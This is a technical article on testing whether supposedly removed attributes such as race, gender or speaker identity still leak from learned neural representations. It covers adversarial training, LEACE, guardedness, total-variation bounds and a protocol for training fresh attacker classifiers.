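# Measuring leakage of supposedly removed attributes from learned representations

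## What a removal claim says and what an attacker can test

A neural network that classifies text, images or speech turns each input into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and makes its prediction from that vector. The vector usually contains more information than the prediction needs. For instance, a network trained to judge the sentiment of tweets also encodes information about the people who wrote them. Attribute removal is the attempt to produce vectors that remain useful for the original task but no longer reveal a particular property, such as gender, race or speaker identity. Researchers also call it concept erasure, or fair representation learning when the aim is to prevent discrimination. They test whether it worked by training a second classifier to predict the property from the vectors and measuring how well it does.

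### The setting

An encoder f maps an input x to a representation h = f(x), and a classifier c predicts a task label y from h. Each input also has an attribute z that h should not reveal. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) studies this problem for text. In its setup, x is a tweet, f is a small recurrent network, y is the tweet's sentiment, and z is the author's race, with dialect as a proxy. Its motivating cases are credit ratings, insurance rates and hiring. Leaving z out of the input does not help in these cases, because other features (for text, the wording) correlate with z.

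Privacy is the other common motive for removing an attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares vectors of chest radiographs instead of the images, so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. The attribute to be removed is whether the image shows a chest tube, which would reveal past invasive treatment. Another participating hospital knows from its records which of its own patients had a tube, so it can train a classifier on its own patients' vectors and apply it to everyone else's.

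That classifier is an attacker, meaning one that someone trains to predict z from h in order to test or exploit a failure of removal. It needs vectors and some examples with known z, but not the encoder or the original inputs. Elazar and Goldberg gave theirs neither. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent recipient of the vectors, who only wants good predictions of y, from an adversarial one, who tries to discriminate by z. A removal claim that holds only for indifferent recipients is much weaker than most readers will assume.

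### Two families of removal method

Adversarial training builds removal into the training of the encoder. Next to the classifier c sits a training discriminator d, which predicts z from h while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. With L for the loss (a number that is small when a prediction is good, usually cross-entropy), the two sides of the game are:

- the discriminator: choose d to minimise L(d(h), z);
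- the encoder and classifier: choose f and c to minimise L(c(h), y) − λ · L(d(h), z).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves both when the classifier predicts y well and when the discriminator predicts z badly. λ sets the relative weight of the two.

Most people implement this with gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) originally introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to make a network that learns from one kind of data, such as synthetic images, work on another, such as real images. The method trains the encoder and discriminator together in one ordinary run of gradient descent by adding a layer between them. On the forward pass, the layer leaves h unchanged. On the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change to lower the loss, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ. The discriminator's weights lie beyond the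 layer, so their gradients are not reversed and the discriminator gets better at predicting z. The encoder's gradients are reversed, so its weights move in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.

Ganin and Lempitsky note that the discriminator's loss indicates how different the groups' representations are only if the discriminator is optimal at telling them apart. Later users have sometimes forgotten this condition. The training procedure does not guarantee it, because the representations the discriminator must separate change with every update of the encoder. Madras and colleagues point out that if the adversary is too weak, the data owner will underestimate how much unfairness a hostile recipient can achieve.

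Post-hoc editing changes the finished vectors without changing the encoder. The best-known current example is LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023), which uses a sample with known z to compute one fixed affine map. The map rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the part that correlates with z, and undoes the rescaling. This takes little compute and no retraining, so it suits people working with a large model that someone else trained. The guarantee covers linear attackers on the data used to fit the map.

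Other editing methods also target nonlinear attackers, but their results are less certain. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes erasure by nonlinear adversaries as often incomplete, and Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, write that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear attack. Both papers propose a replacement, so this criticism supports the case for their own methods, but the mathematics below would also lead us to expect it.

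### Three claims that sound alike

Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute leaked if one can train a classifier that predicts it from h better than chance, and guarded if one cannot. The definition is natural, but "cannot" hides two questions: which classifiers, and how hard did anyone try? "We removed z from h" may mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. This attacker, with this training run, fails to predict z from h.
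2. Every attacker in a named class fails, for example every linear classifier.
3. h and z are statistically independent: the distribution of h is the same whatever the value of z.

Independence implies the class-wide claim for every class of attackers, and a class-wide claim implies that every attacker in that class fails. Neither implication holds in reverse. A single attacker may fail because its learning rate was wrong or it had too few examples, rather than because the attribute was removed.

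Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, make the class-wide claim precise. In their definition, h is guarded with respect to a class V of predictors if using h, rather than ignoring it, reduces the lowest expected cross-entropy achievable within V by less than a small tolerance ε. How much h helps therefore depends on V. They define guardedness for both the population and a finite dataset, but leave open how far a result on the dataset generalizes to the population.

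Guardedness is much weaker than independence. Suppose four tight, equally large clusters of points lie in the plane, one in each quadrant, and opposite quadrants share a value of z. The two groups have the same mean, so the best logistic-regression model ignores position and always predicts even odds. Yet the quadrant determines z exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a downstream four-class classifier built only from linear scores and a softmax can learn to identify the quadrant, so its output reveals z completely. If h were independent of z, nothing computed from h alone could carry information about z.

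In the same picture, a straight line can cut off one corner and put three of the four clusters on the correct side, for an accuracy of 75%. That does not contradict guardedness, because this definition concerns cross-entropy, not accuracy. So anyone claiming guardedness has to state which score they used as well as the class.

Even independence describes only the whole population, and it may not hold once another variable is known. In the smallest counterexample, given by He et al., y and z are two fair coins and h records only whether they differ. Then h alone gives no information about z, but anyone who also knows y can work out z.

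### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Leakage is how much better an attacker predicts z than a stated baseline does, so measuring it requires a way to score predictions. Three scores are commonly used.

Accuracy is the share of examples for which the attacker predicts z correctly. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data so that both values of z are equally common and guessing yields 50%, which makes accuracy easy to interpret. When one value is rare, accuracy is misleading. In the radiographs that He and colleagues use, 1,423 of 19,237 images show a chest tube, so a classifier that always answers "no tube" is right 92.6% of the time.

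Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the attacker's accuracy on the z = 0 examples and its accuracy on the z = 1 examples. The constant answer gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so it scores 50% however rare the tube is. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Chi and colleagues, 2020) uses a related measure, the inference advantage, which is the absolute difference between the two groups in how often the attacker answers "1". For an attacker that does no worse than chance, the advantage equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so it runs from 0 to 1.

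AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to attackers that output a graded score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly drawn example with z = 1 gets a higher score than a randomly drawn example with z = 0, with ties counting one half. It requires no threshold, and a score unrelated to z has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the group sizes. But AUROC is an average over pairs, and He and colleagues warn that an overall value of 0.5 can hide real discrimination inside subgroups.

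### The best any attacker can do

For a binary attribute there is an exact formula for the highest balanced accuracy that any attacker could reach. Suppose first that h takes only finitely many values. Write p₀(h) for the share of the z = 0 group with that value, and p₁(h) for the share of the z = 1 group. An attacker must answer 0 or 1 at each value. If it answers 0, it gets the p₀(h) examples right, and if it answers 1, the p₁(h) examples. The best policy is to answer with the larger of the two every time, which gives

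best balanced accuracy = ½ · Σ max(p₀(h), p₁(h)).

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference. The averages sum to 1 over all values of h, and the half-differences sum to

TV = ½ · Σ |p₀(h) − p₁(h)|,

the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions. Hence

**best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV.**

*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) and *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) both build on this identity. For continuous h, an integral replaces the sum. TV is 0 exactly when h and z are independent, and 1 when the groups do not overlap.

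Here is a case small enough to check by hand, with four possible values of h:

| Value of h | Share of z = 0 group | Share of z = 1 group | Absolute difference | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The total variation distance (TV) is 0.8/2 = 0.4, so the best balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. The best attacker guesses 0 at A and B and 1 at C and D. If it instead ranks the values from A to D, its AUROC is 0.75, so balanced accuracy and AUROC are not on the same scale, even when the leakage is identical.

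A weaker attacker might only be able to distinguish the outer values, A and D, from the inner values, B and C. Half of each group has outer values, so this attacker's balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 however it answers, even with infinite data and perfect training, while a better attacker gets 0.7 on the same representation.

Plain accuracy can miss the leakage entirely, even with the best attacker. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 examples have z = 1. The representation h then takes value D for 40 of them and for 90 of the 900 examples with z = 0. Even at D, where z = 1 is most likely, z = 0 is still more likely. The most accurate attacker possible therefore predicts 0 for every example and scores 90%, the same as it would by ignoring h.

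The formula also explains why attackers matter for fairness. Suppose a lender's classifier approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. If we treat each approval as a guess that the applicant belongs to the favoured group, the classifier is an attacker with a balanced accuracy of 0.6. Madras and colleagues use this argument to show that how well the best attacker can tell the groups apart limits the gap in approval rates for any classifier on top of h.

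### Success refutes, failure does not confirm

Since ½ + ½ · TV is the maximum success rate over all attackers, any particular attacker's success rate over the whole population is a lower bound on it. A test set only estimates that population rate. The whole testing protocol rests on this inequality. If an attacker's balanced accuracy over the population is 0.65, TV is at least 0.3 and independence is false, whether or not the attacker was well chosen. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 shows only that TV is at least 0, which is always true, so it doesn't establish independence.

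For an ordinary neural encoder, the maximum cannot be computed directly. The best attacker compares p₀(h) with p₁(h), the densities of h in the two groups, and *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) points out that these densities are intractable because many inputs may map to the same h. Some methods restrict the encoder so that an upper bound on the maximum, called a certificate, can be proved. Other evaluations search for strong attackers, which gives a lower bound.

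The weakness of adversarial training is that it also relies on a lower bound. The encoder learns to reduce the discriminator's success, but that success is only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, and the most that any attacker could recover need not fall with it. Elazar and Goldberg saw this in practice when new attackers recovered attributes that their training discriminator no longer could.

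Balunović and colleagues built a toy case in which removal is known to be possible. One group's points lie around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), the other's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the task label depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. An encoder that receives z can flip the sign of both coordinates for one group. The groups then coincide, and the first coordinate still predicts the task label almost perfectly. Across 100 random seeds, adversarial training rarely produced a representation that hid the attribute. The example is synthetic and comes from researchers with a rival method, but because such a simple solution exists, the difficulty of the task does not explain the failures.

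### The protocol in order

A test that respects this asymmetry tries hard to make the attacker succeed. It has six steps.

1. **Freeze.** Fix the encoder, and the eraser if there is one, so that the representation can no longer adapt to whatever is attacking it.
2. **Choose attackers.** Assemble a pool of architectures, settings and random seeds, and train each attacker from new random weights. The strongest one counts, because the highest valid lower bound is the most informative.
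3. **Split the data.** Keep separate examples for fitting the removal method, training the attackers, picking the strongest and scoring it. An attacker's score on examples it has already seen does not estimate its true success rate.
4. **Set the baseline.** Work out what a predictor achieves without h. Where y and z are associated, work out also what y alone gives away.
5. **Judge.** Ask whether the margin over the baseline exceeds the noise of a finite test set. If the attacker failed, run the same attacker on representations that certainly contain z, to see whether it could have succeeded at all.
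6. **Report.** Publish the pool, the splits, the baseline and the score with its uncertainty. After a failed attack, word the result as the failure of those attackers, and leave "removed" for cases with a proof.

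## Train a new attacker after removal instead of reusing the discriminator

Adversarial training already produces a classifier for z, the discriminator, so its accuracy is easy to report as the test of removal. That accuracy is usually close to chance. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, judged privacy this way for a sentiment model trained on reviews. For sex and location, their discriminators ended close to the score of always guessing the most common value, which they took to mean that the representation conveyed little information about these attributes. Elazar and Goldberg object that Li et al. did not train a second classifier to check. Without that check, we can't tell whether the representations leaked, because a discriminator can score at chance on vectors from which z is easy to predict.

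### Why a discriminator at chance proves little

Take the simplest discriminator, a logistic regression. It computes a score w·h + b and squashes it into a probability p that z = 1. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the representation is

∂L/∂h = (p − z) · w.

The reversal layer multiplies this gradient by −λ, so the adversarial gradient reaching h lies along w, the discriminator's current weights. It has no component in directions orthogonal to w, even if those directions carry information about z. If the discriminator has hidden layers, the gradient's direction varies from point to point, but the encoder still gets information only about what the discriminator currently responds to.

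This would matter less if w were always the best choice for the current encoder, but the encoder keeps changing. With Elazar and Goldberg's 32-tweet minibatches and 166,000 training tweets, the discriminator makes about 5,200 updates per pass over the data, each on a slightly different version of the representation. Unlike an attacker trained on frozen vectors, it never finishes learning any one version.

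The task loss also changes the encoder. If dialect words help predict sentiment, the task gradient can strengthen them in directions the discriminator currently ignores. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn et al., 2026), a study of removing gender and ethnicity from face-recognition vectors, warns that the attribute can move into directions the classifier no longer uses.

A made-up example shows how this affects the score. Suppose h has two coordinates with independent standard normal noise, the two groups are the same size, and the discriminator is stuck at w = (1, 0), so it uses only the first coordinate.

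| Means of the two groups | Discriminator's accuracy | Accuracy of a fresh linear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 84% | 84% |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 50% | 84% |
| (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | 16% | 84% |
| (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |

The discriminator scores 50% in both the second row, where the signal has moved to the other coordinate, and the last row, where it is gone.

In the third row, the encoder has overshot and swapped the two groups. The objective permits this because the reversed loss is larger when the discriminator is confidently wrong than when it is unsure. *SISER* (2026), a paper on removing speaker identity from a speech emotion recognition model, makes the related criticism that gradient reversal penalises the encoder for being discriminative but sets no target for the representations, so collapsing them onto a single other domain satisfies it equally well. With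 two groups, a swap does not hide the attribute, because reversing the answers of a classifier that is right 16% of the time makes them right 84% of the time. If the discriminator then catches up and the encoder swaps the groups again, accuracy moves above and below 50%, and its average wrongly suggests that the attribute has been removed.

One remedy is to train the encoder to maximize the entropy of the discriminator's output, so that the discriminator gives every value of z the same probability. This removes the incentive to swap, but the equal probabilities still come from only one discriminator with one set of weights.

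A discriminator can also stop working if its weights shrink towards zero, because it then gives nearly the same answer for every input and scores at chance. By the formula above, the gradient reaching the encoder shrinks too, so removal stalls even though the logged accuracy suggests it has succeeded. Hafsati and Loughzali (2026), in *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, do not trust the discriminator's accuracy because, under gradient reversal, it can collapse towards chance while the representation still contains recoverable information.

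The discriminator's score isn't worthless, though. If it is well above chance on held-out examples, it refutes removal as any other attacker's would.

### The 2018 demonstration

Elazar and Goldberg set up their comparison of the discriminator and the attacker so that little except the training could explain a difference between them. Their encoder was a one-layer LSTM, which reads a tweet word by word, and its final state of 300 numbers was the representation. The discriminator had one hidden layer of 300 units. The attacker had the same architecture, learned from the same training tweets, and was scored on the same 10,000 development tweets. They call this the worst possible scenario for the attacker, because it has to learn from the vectors of the same tweets used in adversarial training.

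Elazar and Goldberg used two tasks, predicting whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis or mentions beforehand. The race labels came from a corpus that had inferred them from wording and location, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only labels with a confidence above 80%. The gender and age labels (18–34 or 35 and over) came from manual annotation of 436 Twitter users. Elazar and Goldberg balanced every split on both the task label and the attribute, so knowing the task label doesn't help an attacker predict the attribute.

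They first measured leakage without any removal. Attackers predicted race with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment encoder and 71.5% from the mention encoder. From the mention encoders, attackers also predicted gender with 60.1% accuracy and age with 59.4%. Networks trained directly to predict the attributes reached 83.9% for race, 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age, so the task encoders had retained part of the available information about them. DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, retained nearly all of it, since attackers reached 84.7% for race, 67.2% for gender and 67.1% for age from its vectors.

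Then they added the discriminator. On sentiment and race, its accuracy fell to about 50% early in training and fluctuated around that level afterward. After 50 passes over the data it was 49.0%, but a fresh attacker trained on the same encoder's vectors reached 56.0%. With 10,000 tweets, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is half a percentage point, so sampling noise can't explain why the new attacker scored six points above chance.

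| Task and attribute | Fresh attacker, no removal | Fresh attacker, after adversarial training | Share of the margin over 50% that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Removal worked best in the case people usually quote, 49.0 against 56.0. For gender, it removed only about a sixth of the margin.

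For sentiment and race, the paper reports a gap of 5.0 between attacker and discriminator, although their scores, 56.0 and 49.0, differ by 7.0. The reported gap makes sense as a comparison of distances from 50%, since the attacker is 6.0 points away and the discriminator 1.0. Elazar and Goldberg treat scores below 50% as being as informative as scores above it, because one can flip the answers. By the same arithmetic, the discriminators for gender and age were about half a point from 50%, but the one for mention and race was 3.9 points away, so in that case the discriminator's score was already some sign of leakage.

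Could the result be an artefact of overfitting? The encoder and discriminator might have cleaned the training tweets perfectly, with the cleaning failing to carry over to the development tweets. In that case an attacker trained and scored entirely within the training data should get 50%. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training data and scored them on the other 10%. The accuracies ran from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for mention and race, so the signal was still present in the very tweets on which the encoder had learned to remove it. They also tried the reverse, with 166,000 tweets that had played no part in adversarial training. There the attacker on sentiment and race reached 59.7%, up from 56.0%. (Barrett and colleagues later questioned whether the attackers for mention detection generalise to new samples, a dispute about how to separate the test data.)

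### Stronger discriminators did not fix it

In case the discriminator was too weak, Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways to strengthen it, including enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. A layer of 8,000 units lowered the attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, and a layer of 500 units lowered it on age from 57.3% to 54.3%. For sentiment and race, no larger discriminator beat the original.

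Raising the weight λ had mixed effects and made training unstable. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier never got above 50% accuracy. Training the encoder against an ensemble of discriminators, each with different random starting weights, did somewhat better. On sentiment and race, two discriminators left the attacker at 57.4% accuracy, which is worse than with one, but five brought it down to 54.8%, the lowest figure for that pair. With ten, the model could not learn the main task.

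They also reinitialised the discriminator's weights every few epochs, trained it for a time before its errors reached the encoder, and added hidden layers and dropout. None of these changes improved on the other methods. Reinitialising the weights introduces new attackers during training, but the encoder starts adapting to each one as soon as it begins to learn.

For balanced sentiment and race, the table of these attempts lists thirteen settings in which training succeeded. Calculated from the printed gaps, the discriminator score closest to chance was the one for λ = 3, only 0.1 points from 50%. The fresh attacker on that encoder reached 60.2%, the highest leakage of the thirteen. The ensemble of five had the lowest leakage, although its discriminator score was 2.2 points from 50%, further than most. Tuning the method by the discriminator's score would therefore have selected the leakiest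 encoder, which the paper doesn't point out.

Leakage was worse when the data were unbalanced, with one racial group more common among positive tweets and the other among negative ones. The attackers still trained and tested on balanced data, so they couldn't succeed by predicting sentiment. Their accuracy was 73.5% without removal and 60.6% with the standard discriminator. Larger discriminators raised it to between 63.8% and 69.4%. Only the ensemble of five discriminators lowered it further, to 58.6%.

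To locate the remaining signal, Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of two encoders, one trained without removal and one trained against five discriminators. Attacker accuracy was 59.3% with word vectors from the first encoder and the recurrent part of the second. The opposite combination gave 67.8%, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent part.

Elazar and Goldberg also repeated the standard sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds and compared the ten attackers' predictions on each tweet. The attackers agreed consistently on 946 development tweets and were right on 776 of them. The attribute can therefore be quite easy to predict for a minority of people even when average accuracy is 56%. The consistently classified tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that a rare word gets too few updates during training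 for adversarial pressure to change its vector much. This fits the frequency difference, but they didn't test it by intervening on the words.

### Comparisons from 2026

In the closest recent counterpart, Öztürk and colleagues pass finished face vectors through a learned map, trained to maximise the entropy of a gender classifier that trains alongside it. In one variant, that classifier reached at most 51.8% balanced accuracy at four privacy weights from 10 to 10,000. A separately trained network predicted gender from the same models' output with at least 62.2%.

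That gap is bigger than the one from 2018 but harder to interpret. In this variant, the training classifier received a randomly perturbed version of each vector, while the attacker received the unperturbed version that would be stored. Some of the difference may come from the noise rather than from any lag in the classifier. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release the vectors, because an attacker would get the stored version.

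Their ablations (runs with one component changed or removed) show that adversarial pressure can increase leakage. A linear map with random starting weights leaked 66.3% without the privacy loss, 74.0% with the privacy loss at weight 3, and 71.8% at weight 30. When the same map started from the principal components of the data (the directions in which the vectors vary most), it leaked 51.2% at weight 30. Leakage therefore depended heavily on the encoder's starting weights, which is one more reason to test each trained encoder and not just the method.

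Öztürk and colleagues' training schedule is also meant to keep the classifier from lagging. The classifier gets three updates for each update of the map, at ten times the learning rate, and trains on stored vectors from up to 256 earlier minibatches so that it doesn't forget directions the encoder has left. Replaying the stored vectors made little difference. It changed leakage by at most 0.4 points in three comparisons, and in two of them leakage was slightly lower without it. Öztürk and colleagues base every leakage claim on attackers trained after the map is fixed.

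Hafsati and Loughzali applied the same rule to an attribute with many values. Their model uses the audio of a meeting to predict when a given listener will say something like "mm-hm". To stop it from encoding the listener's identity, they attached a discriminator over the 146 training listeners through a reversal layer. They then froze the model and trained a new classifier with the discriminator's architecture. When the model had been trained without the adversary, the new classifier identified the listener with 69.9% accuracy, against a chance level of 0.69%. At the three adversarial strengths tested, accuracy fell to 68.6%, 66.0% and 55.1%. The strongest setting removed about a fifth of the accuracy and left it at 80 times chance.

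In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predict the age of mice from gene expression and train the encoder to drop attributes of the samples that should not affect the prediction. During training, the discriminator's loss rises and levels off, which they first take as a sign that the encoder suppresses the attributes. They then fit a logistic regression to the finished representation and recover a considerable amount of the signal about those attributes. The regression's balanced accuracy mostly falls as the adversarial weight rises, though not steadily.

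They suggest that the discriminator may have had too little capacity, or that the attributes may correlate with age. Limited capacity seems unlikely to explain much here, because almost any neural network can represent the rule a logistic regression learns. A discriminator that misses such a rule has probably failed to keep up with the encoder.

### How fresh an attacker needs to be

"Post-hoc classifier" can mean several things, and how much you can conclude from a failed attack depends on which one is used. The encoder is frozen in every row below.

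| Attacker | Explanation of a failure that it rules out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator with its old weights | None | Outdated or collapsed weights, and everything below |
| Discriminator trained further | The encoder was still moving | A bad starting point inherited from adversarial training |
| Same architecture, new random weights | The inherited starting point | An unlucky random start |
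| Same architecture, several seeds | An unlucky random start | A pattern this architecture cannot learn |
| Several architectures, several seeds | The blind spots of one architecture | Blind spots common to all of them, or too few examples |

Training the old discriminator further is a useful quick check. If a few more epochs on frozen vectors raise its accuracy on held-out data from 49% to 55%, removal has failed and no further testing is needed. If accuracy stays at 49%, that is only weak evidence of removal, since a network whose weights have collapsed may take very long to recover.

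Training a new attacker with the discriminator's architecture is the right way to find out whether the discriminator's score was misleading, because only the training differs. This was the purpose of the 2018 experiment. As a test of removal, it is close to the minimum, because real attackers need not copy the discriminator's design. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) went further by using a probing classifier with about twice the capacity of the one used in training.

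Attacker seeds and encoder seeds serve different purposes. Training attackers with several seeds on one encoder is a search for the strongest attack on that encoder, so the highest score counts. Training the encoder itself with several seeds shows whether the removal method works reliably, so every result belongs in the report. Öztürk and colleagues retrained four low-leakage settings with two further seeds each and found that the strongest attacker's score varied by at most 0.8 points. That is reassuring for their map but is little evidence about less stable methods.

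### Running the fresh attack

Freezing the encoder requires switching off dropout and fixing the running averages in any normalisation layers, as well as stopping weight updates. Otherwise, the vectors will still change between passes. The attack should also use the vector that others will receive. If the system releases a noise-free mean, the attacker should be tested on the mean, even if the discriminator was trained only on noisy samples.

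The next step is to run every example through the encoder once and save h to a file with its z, its task label and an identifier for the person it came from. The attacker then reads only this file, so other people can repeat the test without the model. Each attack also takes little compute this way, so there is little reason to run only one.

The attacker's inputs should be standardised using the mean and spread of its training examples. In one of Öztürk and colleagues' models, the vectors had bunched up around a single direction, and a deep network trained on them without standardisation or a class-balanced loss put every test face in the majority class. Its balanced accuracy would be exactly 50%, the same as if removal had been perfect.

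The new attacker starts from new random weights and trains until its score on validation examples stops improving. Hafsati and Loughzali's procedure is a reasonable example to follow. They trained on 43,002 audio segments for up to 12 epochs, stopped when performance on a separate set of 4,778 segments had not improved for three epochs, and scored the result once on 6,044 held-out segments.

A low final score is hard to interpret without the training curve. For a balanced binary attribute, a classifier that always gives even odds has a cross-entropy of ln 2, about 0.693. The common patterns are:

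- The training loss is still falling at the last epoch. The attacker isn't finished and its score is too low, so keep going.
- The training loss stays at 0.693 from the start. Either there is nothing to find or the optimisation failed. Try other learning rates, then run the same attacker on vectors known to contain z.
- The training loss falls well below 0.693 while the validation loss rises. The attacker is memorising its examples. Keep the weights from the best validation epoch, and get more examples or regularise more strongly.

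More training doesn't always make a stronger attacker. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), which studies networks that compress images for transmission, tested the same frozen models with two attackers. The second was wider and deeper, trained for ten times as many epochs, and used the best of four learning rates. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the leakage score of one rival method rose from 0.552 to 0.571 with the second attacker, while that of the paper's own method fell from 0.552 to 0.535. The paper acknowledges that the second attacker's learning rate was chosen by accuracy on the training examples and that this attacker can overfit when the signal is weak. It still compares the methods by the second set of scores because every method was tested the same way.

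That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Both attacks ran on identical weights, so the first attacker's 0.552 is still evidence about the new method, even though a bigger attacker did worse. If we use the stronger attack on each method, the difference between the methods is 0.019, about half of the 0.036 from the second test alone.

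## Choose attackers strong enough to find what is left

A newly trained attacker can still miss leftover information if it is the wrong kind of model. A logistic regression cannot find a signal that needs a curved boundary, however long it trains. A deep network can represent that boundary but may fail to learn it. Nobody knows in advance what form the leftover information takes, so a pool should combine attackers that fail for different reasons.

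| Attacker | What it finds | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression, linear SVM) | Differences between the groups' means, even when spread over hundreds of coordinates | Differences in spread or shape, and combinations of coordinates | Seconds, with one setting to tune and almost no dependence on the seed |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network | Smooth curved boundaries and combinations of coordinates | Finely interleaved groups, or everything if training stalls | Minutes on a GPU, with sensitivity to scaling, learning rate and seed |
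| Support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel | Local patterns, including finely interleaved groups | Patterns much finer or coarser than the kernel's width | Memory that grows with the square of the number of examples |
| Tree ensembles (random forests, boosted trees) | Thresholds on single coordinates and combinations of a few | Signals spread thinly over many coordinates | Minutes on an ordinary processor, with no scaling needed |

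The kernel SVM compares training examples in pairs, and for 100,000 examples the full table of similarities takes 40 GB of memory in single precision. So people usually train it on a subsample or approximate the table.

Trees are the least natural choice for learned vectors. Each split compares one coordinate with a threshold, and a single coordinate of a neural representation rarely means much. If the groups differ slightly in each of 300 coordinates, a linear attacker can add up the differences, but a tree has to split on them one at a time. Trees can also miss information that depends on a combination of coordinates. With the four clusters described earlier, where opposite quadrants share a value of z, splitting left from right leaves both halves evenly mixed, so that split doesn't improve the prediction of z. Forests are still worth including because they take little compute and rarely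 fail to train.

### Linear attackers see only the group means

A linear attacker computes a score w·h + b. *LEACE* extends guardedness against such attackers from cross-entropy to every loss that is convex in the prediction. It proves that a representation is linearly guarded in this sense, making linear attackers useless, if and only if every group has the same mean vector, or equivalently, every coordinate of h has zero covariance with z.

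For logistic regression and two equally large groups, the proof is short. Start from w = 0 and b = 0, where the attacker gives even odds for every input. The gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to w is then

E[(½ − z) · h] = (μ₀ − μ₁) / 4,

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two group means. If the means differ, a small step against this gradient lowers the loss, so the attacker learns something. If they are equal, the gradient is zero. Since the loss is convex in the weights, a point with zero gradient is the global minimum, and no other linear attacker does better than even odds.

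LEACE makes the means equal while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − E[h]).

W is the rescaling step described earlier, P keeps only the directions that correlate with z, and W⁺ undoes W. A binary attribute has only one such direction, so a vector of 768 numbers loses one dimension. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, a widely used text encoder, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP, an older method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the directions it used, removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds. Afterwards, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

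On BERT vectors of short biographies, logistic regression could predict gender only at chance after LEACE, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. This is a good result for a linear eraser, but the theorem behind LEACE already determines the outcome of a logistic-regression attack on the data used for fitting, so running one there mainly checks the code. He et al. point out that nonlinear recipients might recover useful task information that linear ones can't.

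Linear scores remain common in recent work. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) scores how strongly a representation encodes a concept by how much a logistic or least-squares probe improves on the best constant guess. By the theorem, that score is zero whenever the groups have the same mean, even if they differ in other ways.

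### Equal means, different spread

Suppose h has two coordinates and both groups form round Gaussian clouds centred on the origin. The standard deviation in each direction is 1 for z = 0 and 3 for z = 1. The means are equal, so LEACE leaves every point unchanged. A logistic regression predicts even odds everywhere.

An attacker that guesses z = 0 inside a circle of radius 2.22 around the origin and z = 1 outside it has a balanced accuracy of 84%, since about 92% of the z = 0 group lies inside and 76% of the z = 1 group lies outside. No attacker can do better, because the two densities are equal on that circle. The best straight line gets 62%, but logistic regression doesn't find it.

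*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effect in real vectors. After a linear method was used to erase gender from GloVe word vectors and BERT vectors, an attacker with a nonlinear kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

### Why guarding one kernel need not stop another

The circle becomes a flat boundary if we add the squared distance from the origin as a third coordinate. In the example above, this coordinate averages 2 in one group and 18 in the other, so a linear attacker on the extended vectors can use the difference in means. Kernel methods get this benefit without writing out the extra coordinates, because a kernel k(h, h′) directly computes the dot product of two extended vectors. A degree-2 polynomial kernel on the plane corresponds to six coordinates, and the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²) to infinitely many.

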